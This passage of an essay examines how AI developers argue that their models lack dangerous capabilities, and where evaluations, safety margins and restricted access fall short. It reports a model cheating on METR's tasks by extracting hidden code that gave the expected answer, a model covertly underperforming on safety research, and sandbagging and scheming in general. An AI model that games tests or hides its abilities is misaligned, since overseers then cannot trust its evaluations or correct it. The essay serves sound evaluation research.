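Δv = vₑ ln(m₀ / m₁)

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. If the exhaust leaves at 2.5 kilometers per second and the fueled rocket is four times as heavy as the empty one, the motor can add at most about 3.5 kilometers per second, however good the crew is. Even this limit applies only to one assembly. If engineers mount the rocket on top of a larger one, the combination can go faster.

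AI evaluators could likewise plan for skilled users and future improvements, but they have no equivalent of the rocket equation. Richard and colleagues point out that developers cannot interpret the inner workings of their most advanced models, so evaluators mainly have to observe how the models respond to selected inputs. An attacker can also change a scaffold in an afternoon, while developing a new missile usually takes years.

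### Leaving a large margin

A developer might concede that tests miss some of an agent's ability but argue that the agent is too far below the danger level for this to matter. METR made this kind of argument about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered two dangers: that AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and that AI agents might obtain resources and keep themselves running without human help.

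METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. An agent with that horizon completes half of the tasks that take a human 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected that, unless the trend broke, OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in the worst case. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to pose either danger.

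The horizon would have to grow 7.4-fold to get from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours. If it doubled every four months, the faster of two trends that METR considered, this would take almost a year. A scaffold that tripled the horizon would cut this to about five months. METR checked two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own Codex, and both appeared to do worse than the one it had used.

METR also treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world performance, because agents had rarely done as well in messy settings as on benchmarks. That is reasonable evidence about the uses METR had observed, but weaker evidence about what an agent could do for a skilled group that prepares the setting to suit it.

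A margin is useful only if evaluators can measure it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a newer set of tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
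|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Only the lowest estimate is below the 20 hours in its earlier report, and the interval around that estimate extends well above 20 hours. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

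### Testing the strongest known assembly

Evaluators can try to build the most dangerous version of a model themselves instead of relying on a margin. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating threats, and for cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on hacking exercises.

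The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" level of capability in both fields. This result helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. The experiment is much better evidence that gpt-oss lacks a dangerous capability than a test of the ordinary model would have been, because attackers could retrain the model too. But it covered only the methods that OpenAI knew and tried in 2025. People who downloaded the model can apply better methods later, and OpenAI can't take back their copies.

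Goemans and colleagues would match the evaluators' effort to the attacker. A modest effort may be enough to support a claim about what people with little technical skill could do with the system. For a claim about governments, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and training until further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might have a private collection of software faults that would make better training data than the evaluators have. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low to allow for this, so testing the strongest assembly also depends on a margin.

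### Limiting access and watching for misuse

If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, evaluators can retrain it more freely than attackers can. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may also have versions without safety training. These advantages make it more plausible that evaluators could outdo attackers. The advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and the developer can't control which other models an attacker uses alongside it.

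Restricting access also changes the claim a developer is making. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used." A developer who relies on restricted access is no longer making that claim. The argument depends partly on the restrictions, so the developer has to test them as well.

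Monitoring after release can reveal that a system has a dangerous capability its developer said it lacked. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers track how people use the system and how attacks are changing, revise the safety case when new risks appear, and be ready to take the system offline quickly. This resembles the follow-on tests that the Department of Defense requires when threats change. The main weakness of monitoring is that an attack can do damage before anyone responds. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

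### Systems that do worse in tests than they could

Unlike a torpedo, an AI system might perform badly because it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system could recognize a test of its hacking ability and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. If evaluators can't rule out sandbagging, a long run of failures may not be evidence that the system lacks the capability.

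A military may keep some of its radars' operating modes unused in peacetime so that opponents can't study them. Intelligence analysts can then look for other evidence of what a radar can do, such as its size and power supply. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model might be failing a test on purpose. They can train the model directly on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing deliberately. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can provide examples of success, such as known software faults. It would not work for methods of attack that no human has discovered.

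Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. METR did so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found none, though it described its evidence as weak. It also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that training had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

### A published inability case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind has published a full inability argument about scheming for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that the model could cause severe harm this way only if it could understand its own situation and match the most skilled humans at acting covertly. It then used tests to argue that the model lacked both abilities.

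*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case that took about four person-months. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model could not reliably do the tasks in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included scaffolds, tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google.

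The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires such skillful concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The crash was an accident, so it is not a direct counterexample to a claim about scheming, but it shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage.

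Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, as a red team would. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, and more information might have closed some of the gaps they found. It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. Supporters of inability arguments often make only modest claims for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one but does not claim that it would be sound, even for near-future systems.

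### A claim that the evidence could support

The developer of the repair agent began with the claim that nobody could use it to break into a company's network. Suppose that it first uses automated runs to find the strongest of five public scaffolds. It then recruits 60 people without security training and gives each of them the agent, that scaffold, and a different test network modeled on a small company's. Each person has 40 hours and $1,000 of computing, and a prize for breaking in. If nobody succeeds, the evidence could support a narrower claim:

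| Element | Narrower claim |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 3 of the agent, running on the developer's computers, with its standard tools and the strongest of five named scaffolds |
| Users | People without security training |
| Effort | Up to 40 hours and $1,000 of computing per attempt |
| Result | They break into networks like those in the test in less than 5% of attempts, at 95% confidence |
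| Expiry | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools or permissions change, a better scaffold appears, or someone uses the agent in a real break-in |

The claim still assumes that the 60 people resemble the attackers it covers, that they tried hard, and that the agent was not sandbagging. The claim doesn't cover specialists, who might break in without any help. To find out how much the agent helps them, the developer would have to compare specialists who have it with similar specialists who don't.

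A success rate just under 5% would also still mean almost 50 break-ins if 1,000 people made such attempts. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a test with about 3,000 people, at 40 hours each, which few developers would pay for every three months.

The narrower claim would therefore seldom be enough to justify releasing a dangerous system, but it could be part of a larger case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes an argument that an AI system is unable to scheme, because the argument doesn't show that every route to harm requires the abilities the system lacks. But the paper finds that the full safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, fixes this by examining the routes separately and adding controls.

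In some fields, developers have already stopped relying only on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards to reduce the danger. OpenAI places the models below that level only in AI self-improvement. A red team can attack safeguards directly, as it would a military network, but failing to get past them would again be weaker evidence than succeeding.
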